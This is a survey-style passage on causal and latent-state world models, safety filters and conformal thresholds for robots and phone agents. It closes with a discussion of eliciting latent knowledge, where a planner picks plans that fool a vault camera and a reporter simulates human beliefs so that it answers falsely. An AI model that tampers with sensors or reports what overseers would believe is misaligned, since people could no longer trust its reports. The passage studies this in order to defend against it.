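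A causal graph, which has an arrow for every direct influence, can sometimes make it possible to estimate an action's effect despite a missing recording. Suppose the operators give each beam a written grade, and a crane driver who hears nothing chooses the load from the grade alone. The crack then affects the load only through the grade, so the builder can compare beams with the same grade, without any record of the noise. Bareinboim and colleagues describe rules, known as the do-calculus, for deriving such answers from a graph and logged data. For some graphs no answer can be derived, including one in which an unrecorded noise influences both load and outcome.

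The graph also has to be right. If the driver can hear the cracks, comparing beams with the same grade gives the wrong number, and the mistake may not show up in the log. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers sometimes defend such assumptions with expert knowledge and sometimes by arguing that they exclude only a negligible part of the possible models. For a safety decision, expert knowledge is the better reason, because the possibility that the driver can hear the cracks is not negligible.

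### When there is no gap

If the data record everything that influences both the action and the outcome, then $P(y \mid a)$ and $P(y \mid do(a))$ are equal once the model accounts for those influences. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) points out that in that case an ordinary model that takes actions as inputs can learn the right probabilities without special causal methods, given enough data on the relevant actions and states.

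A hidden variable isn't necessarily a confounder. Suppose the operators were deaf and loaded 88% of beams heavily, regardless of the beams' condition. The cracks would still be hidden, but about 18 of the 883 heavily loaded beams would collapse, so the collapse rate in the log would be the correct 2%.

When a robot learns from its own experience, the logged actions were chosen from its history. If the log contains that full history and the model uses all of it, the robot's choices carry no further information about the hidden state, so they create no gap between what followed an action in the log and what the action would cause. A gap can arise if the designers leave out part of what the robot used, for example by training the model on video alone when the robot also reacted to sound. Human demonstrations are riskier because people act on perceptions and knowledge that no log contains.

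### Tests with a known hidden cause

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in simulations, where they can add a confounder and know the right answer. An early robotic example, *CAR-DESPOT* (Cannizzaro and Kunze, 2023), simulated a robot on a small grid with an electromagnet next to one square. On that square, the magnet turned the robot's heading by 90 degrees 20% of the time. The robot's reflexes also depended on the magnet, so it chose "up" 85% of the time when its heading was disturbed and 5% of the time otherwise. As a result, about 81% of the "up" moves in the data happened during a disturbance.

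In those data, "up" succeeded with a probability of 0.19, but a robot that chose it deliberately would succeed with a probability of 0.72. Confounding made the action look worse than it was, the opposite of its effect in the beam example. A planner that used the confounded figure usually took a longer route to avoid the square. CAR-DESPOT used the corrected figure and took the short route in all 100 runs.

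The rewards were less decisive. Using a model learned from data, CAR-DESPOT earned 21.9 on average and the ordinary planner 0.7, with standard errors of 9.2 and 7.7. With the true model, the averages were 15.5 and 10.8, a difference well within the noise. The designers also assumed that a survey team had recorded the magnet's influence beforehand, which gave CAR-DESPOT help that a real robot might not get. Each step took 150 seconds of computing.

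Cannizzaro and Kunze also point out that planning with $P(y \mid do(a))$ is not always best, because an agent's first inclination can contain information about the hidden cause. In the beam example, a planner that knows the 2% but hears nothing uses light loads and earns 50 per beam. If it could ask an operator which load he would choose, and then use that load, it would earn about 84, as the operators themselves did.

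Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference next May, varied the strength of the confounding. They prove that in a simple linear system, even a perfectly fitted observational model has an extra squared error of at least $\gamma^2 \lVert V\mu \rVert^2$ when someone sets the action. Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the hidden cause, and $V\mu$ reflects how much the hidden cause's average differs between observed and deliberate actions. In their synthetic test, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 increased the observational model's error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. The two errors were almost equal at $\gamma = 0$, as expected without confounding. Because the better model was given the true structure, the test shows how much error confounding can add, but not that an agent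 could discover the structure itself.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) trains a JEPA model on experiments in a simulator. Each experiment saves the simulator's full state, then runs it once with an action and once with a reference action. The model is trained to predict the difference between the two encoded futures. Both runs start from the same hidden state, so the difference is due to the action. For the beams, the saved states would have to represent the whole stock, because if they all came from beams that operators had chosen for heavy loads, only 0.11% of them would be of cracked beams.

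One synthetic test had four objects that could affect one another and three irrelevant variables. In training, a hidden context made the irrelevant variables change along with the action, and in testing this correlation was reversed. A model that had to pick the one variable the action affected directly chose an irrelevant one in every test case. When training also labelled which variable responded first, the model chose correctly in 99.95% of cases, although this version also used a different setting for how sharply it chose between variables. The model with the lowest prediction error had no component for identifying the directly affected variable, so low prediction error didn't show whether a model could identify it.

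Results from images were more mixed. The control model was trained on the same pairs of futures, but without comparing them. On a simulated pushing task, Do-JEPA's error in predicting effects on the block was about 20% lower than the control's when the test changed the physics, but its error in predicting what happened next was 51–53% higher. Fine-tuning an existing model eliminated that increase, but the reduction in effect error was smaller, at about 13%. The method needs a simulator that can restore its exact state, and Resani and Shi acknowledge that real trials do not share the same state or noise.

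### Where causal structure did not help

Better predictions of effects did not lead to better plans in Do-JEPA's planning test. Across 600 episodes, adding the method to an existing planner changed its success rate by at most three percentage points.

Song and Cai also tested agents built on large language models. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and τ-bench has the agent handle customer requests for a shop or an airline. These are some of the success rates:

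| World model | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Trained on observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Causal, without interventions | not reported | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| True causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Their full method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

The full method did best, but its causal structure may not be the reason. In ALFWorld, an agent with the true causal structure solved only one more task out of 134 than an agent with no world model. On the airline tasks, it did worse than the sequence model. Presentation had a large effect in a separate τ-bench test, where highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of the agent with the true structure from 45% to 75% without changing that structure. Song and Cai caution that results without confidence intervals are diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. The tasks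 also did not include a controlled hidden cause, so they cannot show that removing confounding produced the gains.

Madapathi's study separates causal structure from confounding more cleanly, because its training data came from random interventions. He built seven synthetic systems with 10 or 20 variables. A planner simulated six possible actions, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe, and chose among the rest. In the scores below, 0 matches the safety record of a planner that knows the true system, and 1 matches one that assumes actions have no effect:

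| Model | 10 variables, familiar actions | 10 variables, new combinations | 20 variables, familiar actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal structure on the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal structure on learned codes | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Causal structure helped most when the planner considered setting two variables at once, which never happened in training. The model can handle new combinations by combining effects it learned separately. The 0.06 advantage on familiar actions with 10 variables was within the noise, and the 20-variable results come from only two systems.

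With learned codes, the same architecture did worse than every model without causal structure. When an action set the third observed variable, for example, the model changed the third number in its code, but nothing in training had made that number represent the third variable. World models that plan in a latent state could have the same problem, because a causal graph over the wrong variables can be worse than no graph. Explicitly fixing the variable that an action sets, as the do-operator prescribes, added little. The model on observed variables scored 0.25 with this rule and 0.26 when it had to learn the behaviour from data.

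Madapathi has withdrawn the 36-fold safety improvement claimed in an earlier version of the paper. When he re-examined the model from that version, he found that it had learned an empty causal graph in every run, and that the test had mainly measured whether models could handle action values outside the training range. In the new study, even a planner given the true graph scored 0.24 with 10 variables, barely better than with the learned graph. He attributes the remaining errors to noisy observations, which affect both what the model learns and the planner's starting state.

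## Do trained models recover hidden state from history?

In the last example, the operators could hear which beams were cracked when the crane lifted them. Suppose a microphone now records that noise. When someone later chooses a load, the beam is lying still and the current sensor readings look normal, but the earlier recording shows whether the beam is cracked. A world model can forecast the collapse only if its latent state retains information about the noise or it can retrieve the recording. Cracked and intact beams now have different histories, unlike in the light-load record, so success depends on how well the model uses those histories.

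### Same screen, different future

Phone apps are convenient for testing this because researchers can check the phone's actual state. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) studies world models that predict an Android phone's next screen from the current screen and a proposed action. Agents that operate phones use such models to compare actions before taking one. Most of these models receive only the current screen, so they can confuse different states that look the same on screen, a problem called state aliasing.

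The paper's benchmark, StateAliasBench, consists of 800 pairs of real interactions. Both members of a pair have the same current screen and the same next action, but a different hidden state and a different outcome. There are 200 pairs in each of four families:

| Hidden state | How the two histories can differ | Shared next action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored files | One confirms a file move, the other cancels it | Search for the file | File listed, or no matches |
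| Clipboard | Each copies a different text | Paste | Different text appears |
| Ordered lists | Each queues the same songs in a different order | Open the queue | Different order appears |
| Timers | Each starts the same timer at a different time | Wait, then open notifications | Timer has gone off, or has not |

In one of the file pairs, both histories begin with a user choosing a file and starting to move it to another folder. The user confirms the move in the first history and cancels it in the second. In both, the user then goes to the same empty search box, so the two screens match exactly. The next action in both is to type the file's name. The first phone lists the file, and the second shows no results.

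For each of two world models, the experimenters compared the complete inputs the model would receive, including the prompt and the processed image, and found them identical within all 800 pairs. They also replayed 25 of the pairs three times, and each history led to the same outcome every time. The different outcomes within pairs therefore come from the hidden state, not chance.

### The loss that no screen-only model can avoid

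Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the true distributions of the next screen after the two histories, which occur with frequencies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. A model that receives only the screen and the action has to give one forecast $q$ for both. Under the logarithmic score, its average extra loss compared with a forecaster who knows the history is

$$\sum_b \pi_b\, D(P_b \,\|\, q) = \sum_b \pi_b\, D(P_b \,\|\, m) + D(m \,\|\, q), \qquad m = \pi_A P_A + \pi_B P_B,$$

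where $D(P\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $\log_2 (P/q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$. The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $q = m$, so the best shared forecast is the mixture of the two futures. The loss that remains is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $P_A$ and $P_B$. If the futures are equally likely and have no outcome in common, the mixture gives every outcome half its true probability. The ratio is then always 2, and the loss is exactly one bit.

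The prediction penalty for ignoring history is much smaller for the beams. If the recorded noise reveals every crack and builders put heavy loads on randomly chosen beams, ignoring the noise increases a model's average prediction loss by about 0.14 bits per heavy load, because only 2% of beams are cracked. It adds no loss on light loads. Training on average error therefore provides only a weak incentive to retain information about the noise, although forgetting it can lead to a planning loss of 10,000.

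### Missing information and model error

A model can give a bad forecast because its input lacks something or because it uses its input badly. *The GUI Is Not the State* separates the two. Let $U_t$ be whatever the model receives in addition to the current observation and action. Its loss above that of an ideal forecaster with the full history is

$$\underbrace{I(h_t;\, o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, U_t)}_{\text{missing information}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\, D\big(p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, U_t)\,\big\|\, q(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, U_t)\big)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

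The first term measures how much the history would add to the model's input. The second measures how far the model's forecast is from the best forecast possible from that input.

Suppose a model gives even odds to two equally likely futures and so loses one bit. If it received only the screen, the loss is entirely due to missing information, and a larger network would not recover it. If it received the full history, no information is missing and the loss is all model error. Adding history therefore helps only if the model error stays below the information gained. For the beams this margin is small, since an error of more than 0.14 bits per heavy load would cancel the benefit of the recording.

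This analysis treats two histories as equivalent if each possible next action would lead to the same next screen after both. Predictive state representations use a stricter definition, which requires the same predictions for all action sequences. A state could therefore pass the one-step test and still omit a hidden fault that takes two actions to appear.

### What raw history added

The experimenters tested Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, two models that predict the next screen by writing code to display it. They kept both models' weights fixed. A pair counted as correct only if the model predicted the right outcome for both histories. Averaged over the four families, the shares of correct pairs were:

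| Input besides the screen and action | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Raw history | 13% | 15% |
| State recovered from the history | 79% | 81% |
| True state | 91% | 94% |

We can learn little about the models from their scores of 0%, because the design makes that score nearly certain. Any model that gives the same output for the same input can be right about at most one member of each pair.

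The raw-history condition is more informative because the input contains evidence of the hidden state. Nearly all the correct pairs were in the clipboard family, where Code2World scored 51% and gWorld 46%. They scored 2% and 14% respectively on files, 0% and 1.5% on ordered lists, and both scored 0% on timers. History also made some individual forecasts worse. When each history was scored separately, Code2World's share of correct file screens fell from 29% to 12%.

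It would be natural to conclude that the models failed to find the relevant event in a long record. But a further experiment suggests another explanation, at least for files and timers. The experimenters supplied the recovered state directly, then added more help in stages. These are the shares of correct pairs, with the raw-history scores for comparison:

| Input | Files, Code2World | Files, gWorld | Timers, Code2World | Timers, gWorld |
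|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 2% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovered state | 1% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| State and the action's consequence | 4% | 14.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a screen layout | 26% | 40.5% | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| Full interface | 78.5% | 85.5% | 84% | 88.5% |

The models did about as badly when given the recovered state as when they had to find it in the history. Even telling them the action's consequence barely helped. Neither model had been trained on descriptions of hidden state in this form, so they may have scored low on the raw history because they could not use such information, whether or not they could find it.

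The full interface does much of the forecasting itself. If a timer has 300 seconds left and the action is to wait 360 seconds, a fixed rule determines that the timer will have gone off. The interface then requests a screen with a "Time's up" notification and a "Stop" button, and the world model only has to draw it. The scores of 79% and 81% therefore measure state recovery, hand-written rules and drawing together, and do not show that either world model learned how timers work.

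### A model trained to recover the state

The component that reads the history provides better evidence on recovery. It is a two-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images. The experimenters trained it on 2,538 histories labelled with the phone's true state, and it outputs a short record such as "timer active, 300 seconds remaining". It recovered the right state for both members of 85% of pairs, with little difference between families.

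The model also recovered the state in 85% of histories in a separate test of longer records, which had between 4 and 32 actions in a controlled part of the history. Changing the apps involved lowered the score to 80%, and to 72% for timers. So a fairly small model can recover hidden state from a history when its training rewards exactly that.

The model had a good deal of help, though, because the experimenters chose the four families in advance and an instruction specifies which kind of state to look for each time. The model has no output for a fifth kind, such as a muted microphone, just as the builder's belief did not include the possibility of corrosion.

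### From better forecasts to finished tasks

The paper also tested whether recovered state helps an agent in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 ordinary phone tasks. The agent proposes possible actions, Code2World predicts the screen after each one, and the agent then chooses. Only Code2World receives the recovered state. The numbers of completed tasks were:

| Agent | No world model | With Code2World | With Code2World and recovered state |
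|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 68 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 | 52 | 55 |

Recovered state adds 1.72 and 2.58 percentage points, or two and three tasks. The paper also reports these as relative gains of 66.4% and 74.8%, which compare the extra tasks with those gained from the world model alone. That is two extra tasks compared with three in the first case, and three compared with four in the second.

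The smaller agent succeeded at three new tasks and still succeeded at every task it had completed before. This is mildly encouraging, but if gains and losses were equally likely, three changes would all be gains one time in eight. All three new successes involved files: deleting one, moving one and saving a copy of a receipt. Most AndroidWorld tasks were not designed to depend on hidden state, so a small effect would not be surprising, but these numbers are too small to establish one.

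### Objects behind an obstacle

A robot has a similar problem when something moves out of view. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests this in three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot arm pushes an object that may be behind an occluder. In the second, an agent navigates a maze whose corridors look alike. In the third, a kitchen routine, an early mistake can make a later step impossible without any immediate visible sign.

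Their method, CLWM, starts from a world model that updates a compact state at every step. From a recorded moment, it samples 64 action sequences and predicts eight steps ahead for each. The simulator supplies the true outcome of each sequence, such as where the hidden object ends up. Training then makes the codes of predicted futures more similar if they share an outcome and less similar if they don't, with particular emphasis on futures that look alike.

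| Model | Push, success | Maze, success | Kitchen, score | Kitchen failures from overrated plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly to reconstruct images | 47.8% | 52.4% | 43.2 | 31.5% |
| Best comparison model | 65.1% | 67.3% | 62.8 | 18.4% |
| CLWM | 74.6% | 78.9% | 72.3 | 9.7% |
| CLWM without look-alike pairs | 67.5% | 69.1% | not reported | 16.8% |

The last column, which is the most relevant to safety, gives the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan that the model rated highly but that turned out badly. Removing the look-alike pairs eliminated most of CLWM's advantage there and in the other two tasks. This fits the earlier touch experiment by Tan and colleagues, where the training target also mattered.

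However, CLWM was trained with labels of true outcomes that the comparison models never received. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test a comparison model with the same labels, but one of their results suggests that the labels alone do not explain CLWM's advantage. When they chose CLWM's contrasting pairs at random but still trained it with the labels, success on the pushing task fell to 68.1%, only three points above the best comparison model.

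The maze results give weaker evidence that CLWM handles hidden state in particular. When the corridors were as hard to tell apart as the test allowed, CLWM succeeded in 66% of episodes and the best comparison model in 55%. That 11-point gap is almost the same as in the default maze. If CLWM were especially good at using history to tell similar places apart, we might expect its advantage to grow as the corridors became more alike. None of the comparisons removes the history, so they do not show how much any of these models relied on it.

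### Looking away and back

Video world models generate a scene frame by frame as a user moves a camera through it. When the camera turns away from a chair and back again, the chair should still be there. Several benchmarks test this. It matters for planning in cases like the earlier example, where an obstacle dropped out of the robot's view.

A wrong chair could mean that the model lost the information, or that small errors built up in the frames it generated along the way. Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SceneMemBench*, separate these possibilities by giving six models the same true recording and asking for only the short return movement. They then compare the last frame with the real one, using among other measures a similarity score of up to 1:

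| Model | Return to a view already seen | Same scene from a new position |
|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SANA-WM | 0.62 | 0.33 |

All six did worse from a new position. The scoring was slightly more lenient for views already seen, because it allowed for small camera errors, but the average gap remained when Si and colleagues used the same rule for both. Recognising an old picture is easier than working out where things are. New positions matter more for planning, since a robot rarely returns to exactly where it first saw an obstacle.

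The ranking changed when the models had to generate the whole trip themselves. Matrix-Game 3.5 had led the six models on four of six measures for new positions, but it now scored 0.13 out of 1 for spatial layout, the second lowest of eight models. Given its earlier results, this low score is weak evidence that it cannot use a true history. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was tested only this way, had the best average scores, but its layout score was 0.82 for familiar views and only 0.52 for new positions. In some of its failures, the camera returned to a different scene.

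*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made the camera look away and back three times. Averaged over nine models, the score for an object's appearance fell by 0.23 between the first return and the third. Some of that drop came from the camera drifting off course, but even when the camera left and returned properly, scores for the surroundings fell by about 0.14 to 0.15. One successful return is therefore weak evidence that the model will get the scene right on later returns.

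They also changed how much history one model, LingBot-World v2, could use. Its score for keeping a person's identity was 0.53 with the full history and 0.39 with only recent frames, so it was clearly using the older ones. With recent frames plus older ones that showed the relevant view, it scored 0.55 and ran faster, but the full history was better for the appearance and shape of objects.

### What happens while nobody is looking

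A safe planner also has to predict changes that happen out of view. Water keeps pouring and a car keeps moving when the camera turns away. *LiveWorld* (2026) argues that earlier video world models freeze whatever leaves the frame, and proposes a system that keeps updating it. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests models on such processes by turning the camera away, blocking the view or switching off the light. *MemoBench* (2026) tested ten models on 360 videos in which objects disappear and return, and none reliably kept track of them.

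Of the nine models Zhou and colleagues tested, HY-WorldPlay was the best at preserving static scenes but scored only 0.29 on events, while LingBot-World scored 0.81. HY-WorldPlay's low score mostly reflects a failure to begin events on request, so it is weak evidence that a model can remember a scene well and still fail to update it out of view. If an event did not visibly start before the camera turned away, the scoring gave zero for everything that followed, and HY-WorldPlay started only 31.7% of events. For the events it did start, it earned about 93% of the available points (0.294 divided by 0.317).

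*World Observer* (2026) criticises several of these benchmarks, including *MemoBench*, for using a vision-language model to judge whether an object's return looks natural, which does not check where the object actually went. A car that drove out of view could look natural at many points along the road, but a planner that predicts the wrong one may steer into the car. The Android pairs avoid this problem because the experimenters checked each outcome against the phone's actual state.

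## What can training do when sensors do not show the danger?

In the phone tests, the history always contained evidence of the hidden state. A colour camera pointed at a pan of hot wax provides much less evidence, because it shows the wax melting but not how hot it is. Giving the robot a longer memory of these images does not let it measure the temperature. The robot's designers can add a thermal camera, or use one only during training. If they have no suitable sensor, they can still make the robot more cautious.

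In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tried all of this on a robot arm. They distinguish two ways in which observations can be inadequate. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is violating a safety limit now. In a prediction gap, they show a violation once it happens but give no reliable warning. Their wax task has an estimation gap. Their other task, tilting an opaque bottle that may be full of rice, has a prediction gap. The beams also have a prediction gap, because a collapse is visible once it happens.

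### A pan of wax on a hot plate

A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and has to lift it before the wax overheats. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the arm up and down, and trained Dreamer-type world models on them. One model received only colour images, and another received both colour and thermal images. Each model had its own safety filter, with a fallback policy that took over when the filter predicted danger.

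In the test, a simple policy kept the pan on the plate until the filter intervened. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter lifted it in 3 of 20. The colour-only filter could intervene and still leave the pan on the plate because its fallback policy had not learned to respond by lifting it.

The colour-only model also learned something from the thermal camera, since its "safe" and "unsafe" training labels came from thermal images, but one label per frame was evidently not enough.

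A simulated version of the task suggests why. A vehicle starts cold and stationary inside a hot circle and has to leave before it overheats. Thermal images show its temperature at every moment, but colour images show a burn only after it has left the circle. With the filter trained with thermal images, the vehicle left in time. With the colour-only filter, it stayed inside, because every visible burn in the training data appeared after an exit, so leaving looked dangerous and staying looked safe. More recordings from the same camera would have repeated this misleading pattern.

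### Why accuracy hides the gap

A designer would like to know before running the robot whether its sensors miss the danger. The obvious test is to train a classifier to tell safe moments from unsafe ones and measure its accuracy. On the wax task, a classifier using colour images was right 87% of the time, which seems adequate given that the camera can't measure heat.

Accuracy can be high simply because one answer is common. If we call every beam intact on the basis of a photograph, we are right 98% of the time and have learned nothing about any of them. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate how much the observation $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

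$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The measure is 0 if the observation is uninformative and 1 if it determines the label. For the beams, the photograph alone scores 0. Adding the scan that finds 90% of cracks raises the measure to about 0.85, although accuracy rises only from 98% to 99.8%.

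The robot results show the same pattern:

| Task and input | Accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.870 | 0.221 |
| Wax, thermal | 0.969 | 0.801 |
| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.853 |
| Vehicle, colour | 0.864 | 0.182 |
| Vehicle, thermal | 0.982 | 0.909 |
| Vehicle, both | 0.981 | 0.903 |

Nobody can calculate $H(Y \mid X)$ exactly for camera images, so Kim and colleagues freeze the world model's image encoder, train a linear classifier on its codes, and use the classifier's average logarithmic loss instead. That loss cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the information. A low estimate might mean that the images lack the evidence, that the encoder dropped it, or that a linear classifier can't extract it. The final wax estimates rest on only four held-out recordings, so the exact value of 0.221 is not very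 reliable, although the difference from 0.801 is large.

The measure also covers only the present. Spilled rice is easy to see on a table, so a camera could score well for showing whether rice has spilled and still give no warning before a spill. The designer has to test the forecasts to find a prediction gap.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

For the wax, Kim and colleagues also trained a third model. It receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image, so the robot needs the thermal camera during training and not afterwards. The results of the 20 trials with each filter were:

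| World model | Pan lifted | Brightness of the wax at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and thermal images | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour images, trained to reconstruct both | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The wax counts as overheated when its brightness in the thermal camera image exceeds 0.75. The filter that could observe the heat consistently intervened just below this limit. The filter trained to reconstruct thermal images always lifted the pan, but earlier on average and at much more varied temperatures.

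Its encoder scored only 0.15 on normalised information, no better than the ordinary colour-only model, as we should expect, because a new training target adds no information to the image. But the model did learn how actions affect temperature. When it forecast 16 steps ahead without new images, its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe outcomes was 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received thermal images. (F1 has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed and false classifications.) Kim and colleagues say they can't tell whether the benefit came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how it changes.

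So the robot learned a safe response without learning when it was necessary. This supports the idea that a planner can act well without knowing the hidden state, at least when one action is safe in every case. Lifting the pan is safe at any temperature, just as a light load is safe on any beam. Suppose the builder X-rayed some beams while training a model but had no X-ray machine afterward. The model could learn how common cracks are, so its planner would use light loads, but the planner still couldn't tell which beams were intact.

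The perfect score calls for some caution. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the lift rate goes down to 80%. Kim and colleagues also reported the best of several versions of each filter saved during training, because training was somewhat unstable. The larger limitation is that the designers had to suspect heat and bring a thermal camera, and nothing in the method would have led them to do so.

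### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the other task, the arm tilts a bottle that is either full of rice or empty. If it is full, rice falls out, and more than five grains on the table count as a spill. The camera doesn't show what is inside, but a touch sensor in the gripper gives evidence of whether the bottle contains rice. One world model used only the camera, and another also used touch.

A separate policy proposes the next 16 actions, which take about a second. The world model forecasts the result, and a classifier estimates the chance of a spill at each forecast moment. If the highest estimate is below a threshold $\epsilon$, the arm carries out the first eight actions and the check starts again. Otherwise the arm stops.

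The camera-only model could represent a spill, but for many of the action sequences that caused one, it predicted a lower chance of spilling than the model with touch did. This problem barely showed in its overall test results. On 16-step forecasts, its F1 score was 0.988, compared with 0.991 for the model with touch. The two models disagreed on less than 1% of the cases, and the model with touch was right in about three-quarters of those.

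### Setting the threshold from known failures

Kim and colleagues did not retrain the camera-only model. They made its filter stricter using conformal prediction, a statistical method that chooses a threshold from past errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Tilt a full bottle 50 times without a filter, so that it spills each time.
2. For the action sequence that caused each spill, record the highest chance of spilling that the model had predicted.
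3. Choose the share of spill-causing sequences that the filter may wrongly approve. Kim and colleagues chose $\alpha = 12\%$.
4. Sort the 50 predictions from highest to lowest and use number $\lceil 51 \times 0.88 \rceil = 45$ as the threshold. This is the sixth-lowest prediction.

This works because, if a new spill-causing sequence comes from the same process as the original 50, its prediction is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The filter wrongly approves the new sequence only if its prediction takes one of the six lowest places, which has a probability of $6/51$, or 11.8%.

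The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model. The camera-only filter therefore had to stop the arm whenever the predicted chance of a spill was 2% or more, because the model had predicted chances about that low for some real spills.

Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Filter | Full bottles that spilled | Empty bottles it allowed the arm to tilt |
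|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both spill rates are close to the 12% target, given the small number of trials. The difference is in the harmless pours, where the camera-only filter stopped the arm 82% of the time.

A filter that ignored the camera and approved 12% of all pours at random would satisfy the same guarantee. The camera-only filter approved 7 of 50 full bottles and 9 of 50 empty ones, so in this test it was hardly better than chance at telling them apart. Calibration prevented most of the spills by preventing most of the pours, without giving the filter any more information about whether a bottle was full.

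### What the guarantee assumes

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration runs and the later runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of bottle, another grain or a retrained tilting policy could break this assumption. A planner that searches thousands of plans for one that the model rates as safe could also break it, because such a search tends to find plans on which the model is wrong, and these will not resemble the plans used for calibration. This problem did not arise in the rice task because the policy proposed its actions without regard to the filter's estimate.

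The method also needs examples of accidents. With a limit of $\alpha$, the calibration set must contain at least $1/\alpha - 1$ failures, or the only valid threshold blocks everything. Eight spills are enough for a 12% limit, but a 1% limit requires 99 failures and a 0.1% limit requires 999. Spilled rice is easy to clean up, but collecting 99 failures by letting beams collapse would cost the builder 990,000.

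These experiments also cover only two tasks, and the researchers chose both so that they knew the hidden variable and had a sensor for it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex environments it is harder to identify when a latent state leaves out something that matters for safety. The results show that these remedies can work once someone has identified what is missing.

### When a plan changes what the sensors show

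The colour-only vehicle avoided seeing a burn by staying in the heat. A planner with more actions available could avoid observing harm much more thoroughly by interfering with the sensors.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's complicated machinery. Its predictor takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. A planner searches for action sequences whose forecasts look good to people. One of these sequences might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The predictor would correctly forecast a reassuring image, so the planner might choose that sequence.

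In this example, the harm does not appear in the camera feed, so every forecast of the feed can be right and still not reveal it. Making the predictor more accurate does not help, and neither does giving it more data or memory. More cameras do help, and Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent ones, but they do not want to rely on this because a sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool those cameras as well.

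One proposal is to get the missing fact from the predictor. To forecast what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering internally. If people could read that information, they could reject the plan. The problem of training a model to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

A model plausibly represents tampering when the image it must forecast depends on how the tampering works. It is less likely to represent a harm that leaves the image unchanged. For example, a model trained on light loads can forecast perfectly without representing cracks, and then no method could elicit knowledge of a crack from it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) may therefore help when the sensors miss a fact that the model has inferred, but it can't make up for evidence that the model never received.

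### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest way to elicit the information is to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can provide the answers in easy cases, where they understand everything that happened, in the hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in the building, the translator checks those positions for the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. Both give the right answer in every easy case, so they have the same training loss. When the diamond is gone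 but the camera shows a picture of it, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A planner that relied on the simulator would again have an incentive to choose plans that fool people.

Human mistakes in the training answers make matters worse, because a simulator reproduces them and a translator does not. Training then favours the simulator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It calls an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world, and an agent robustly capable if it gets the highest possible training reward under a range of conditions. Suppose the checker (the people or programs that check the answers) never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among robustly capable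 agents, it may produce one that simulates the checker instead of an honest one. If the checker makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the checker.

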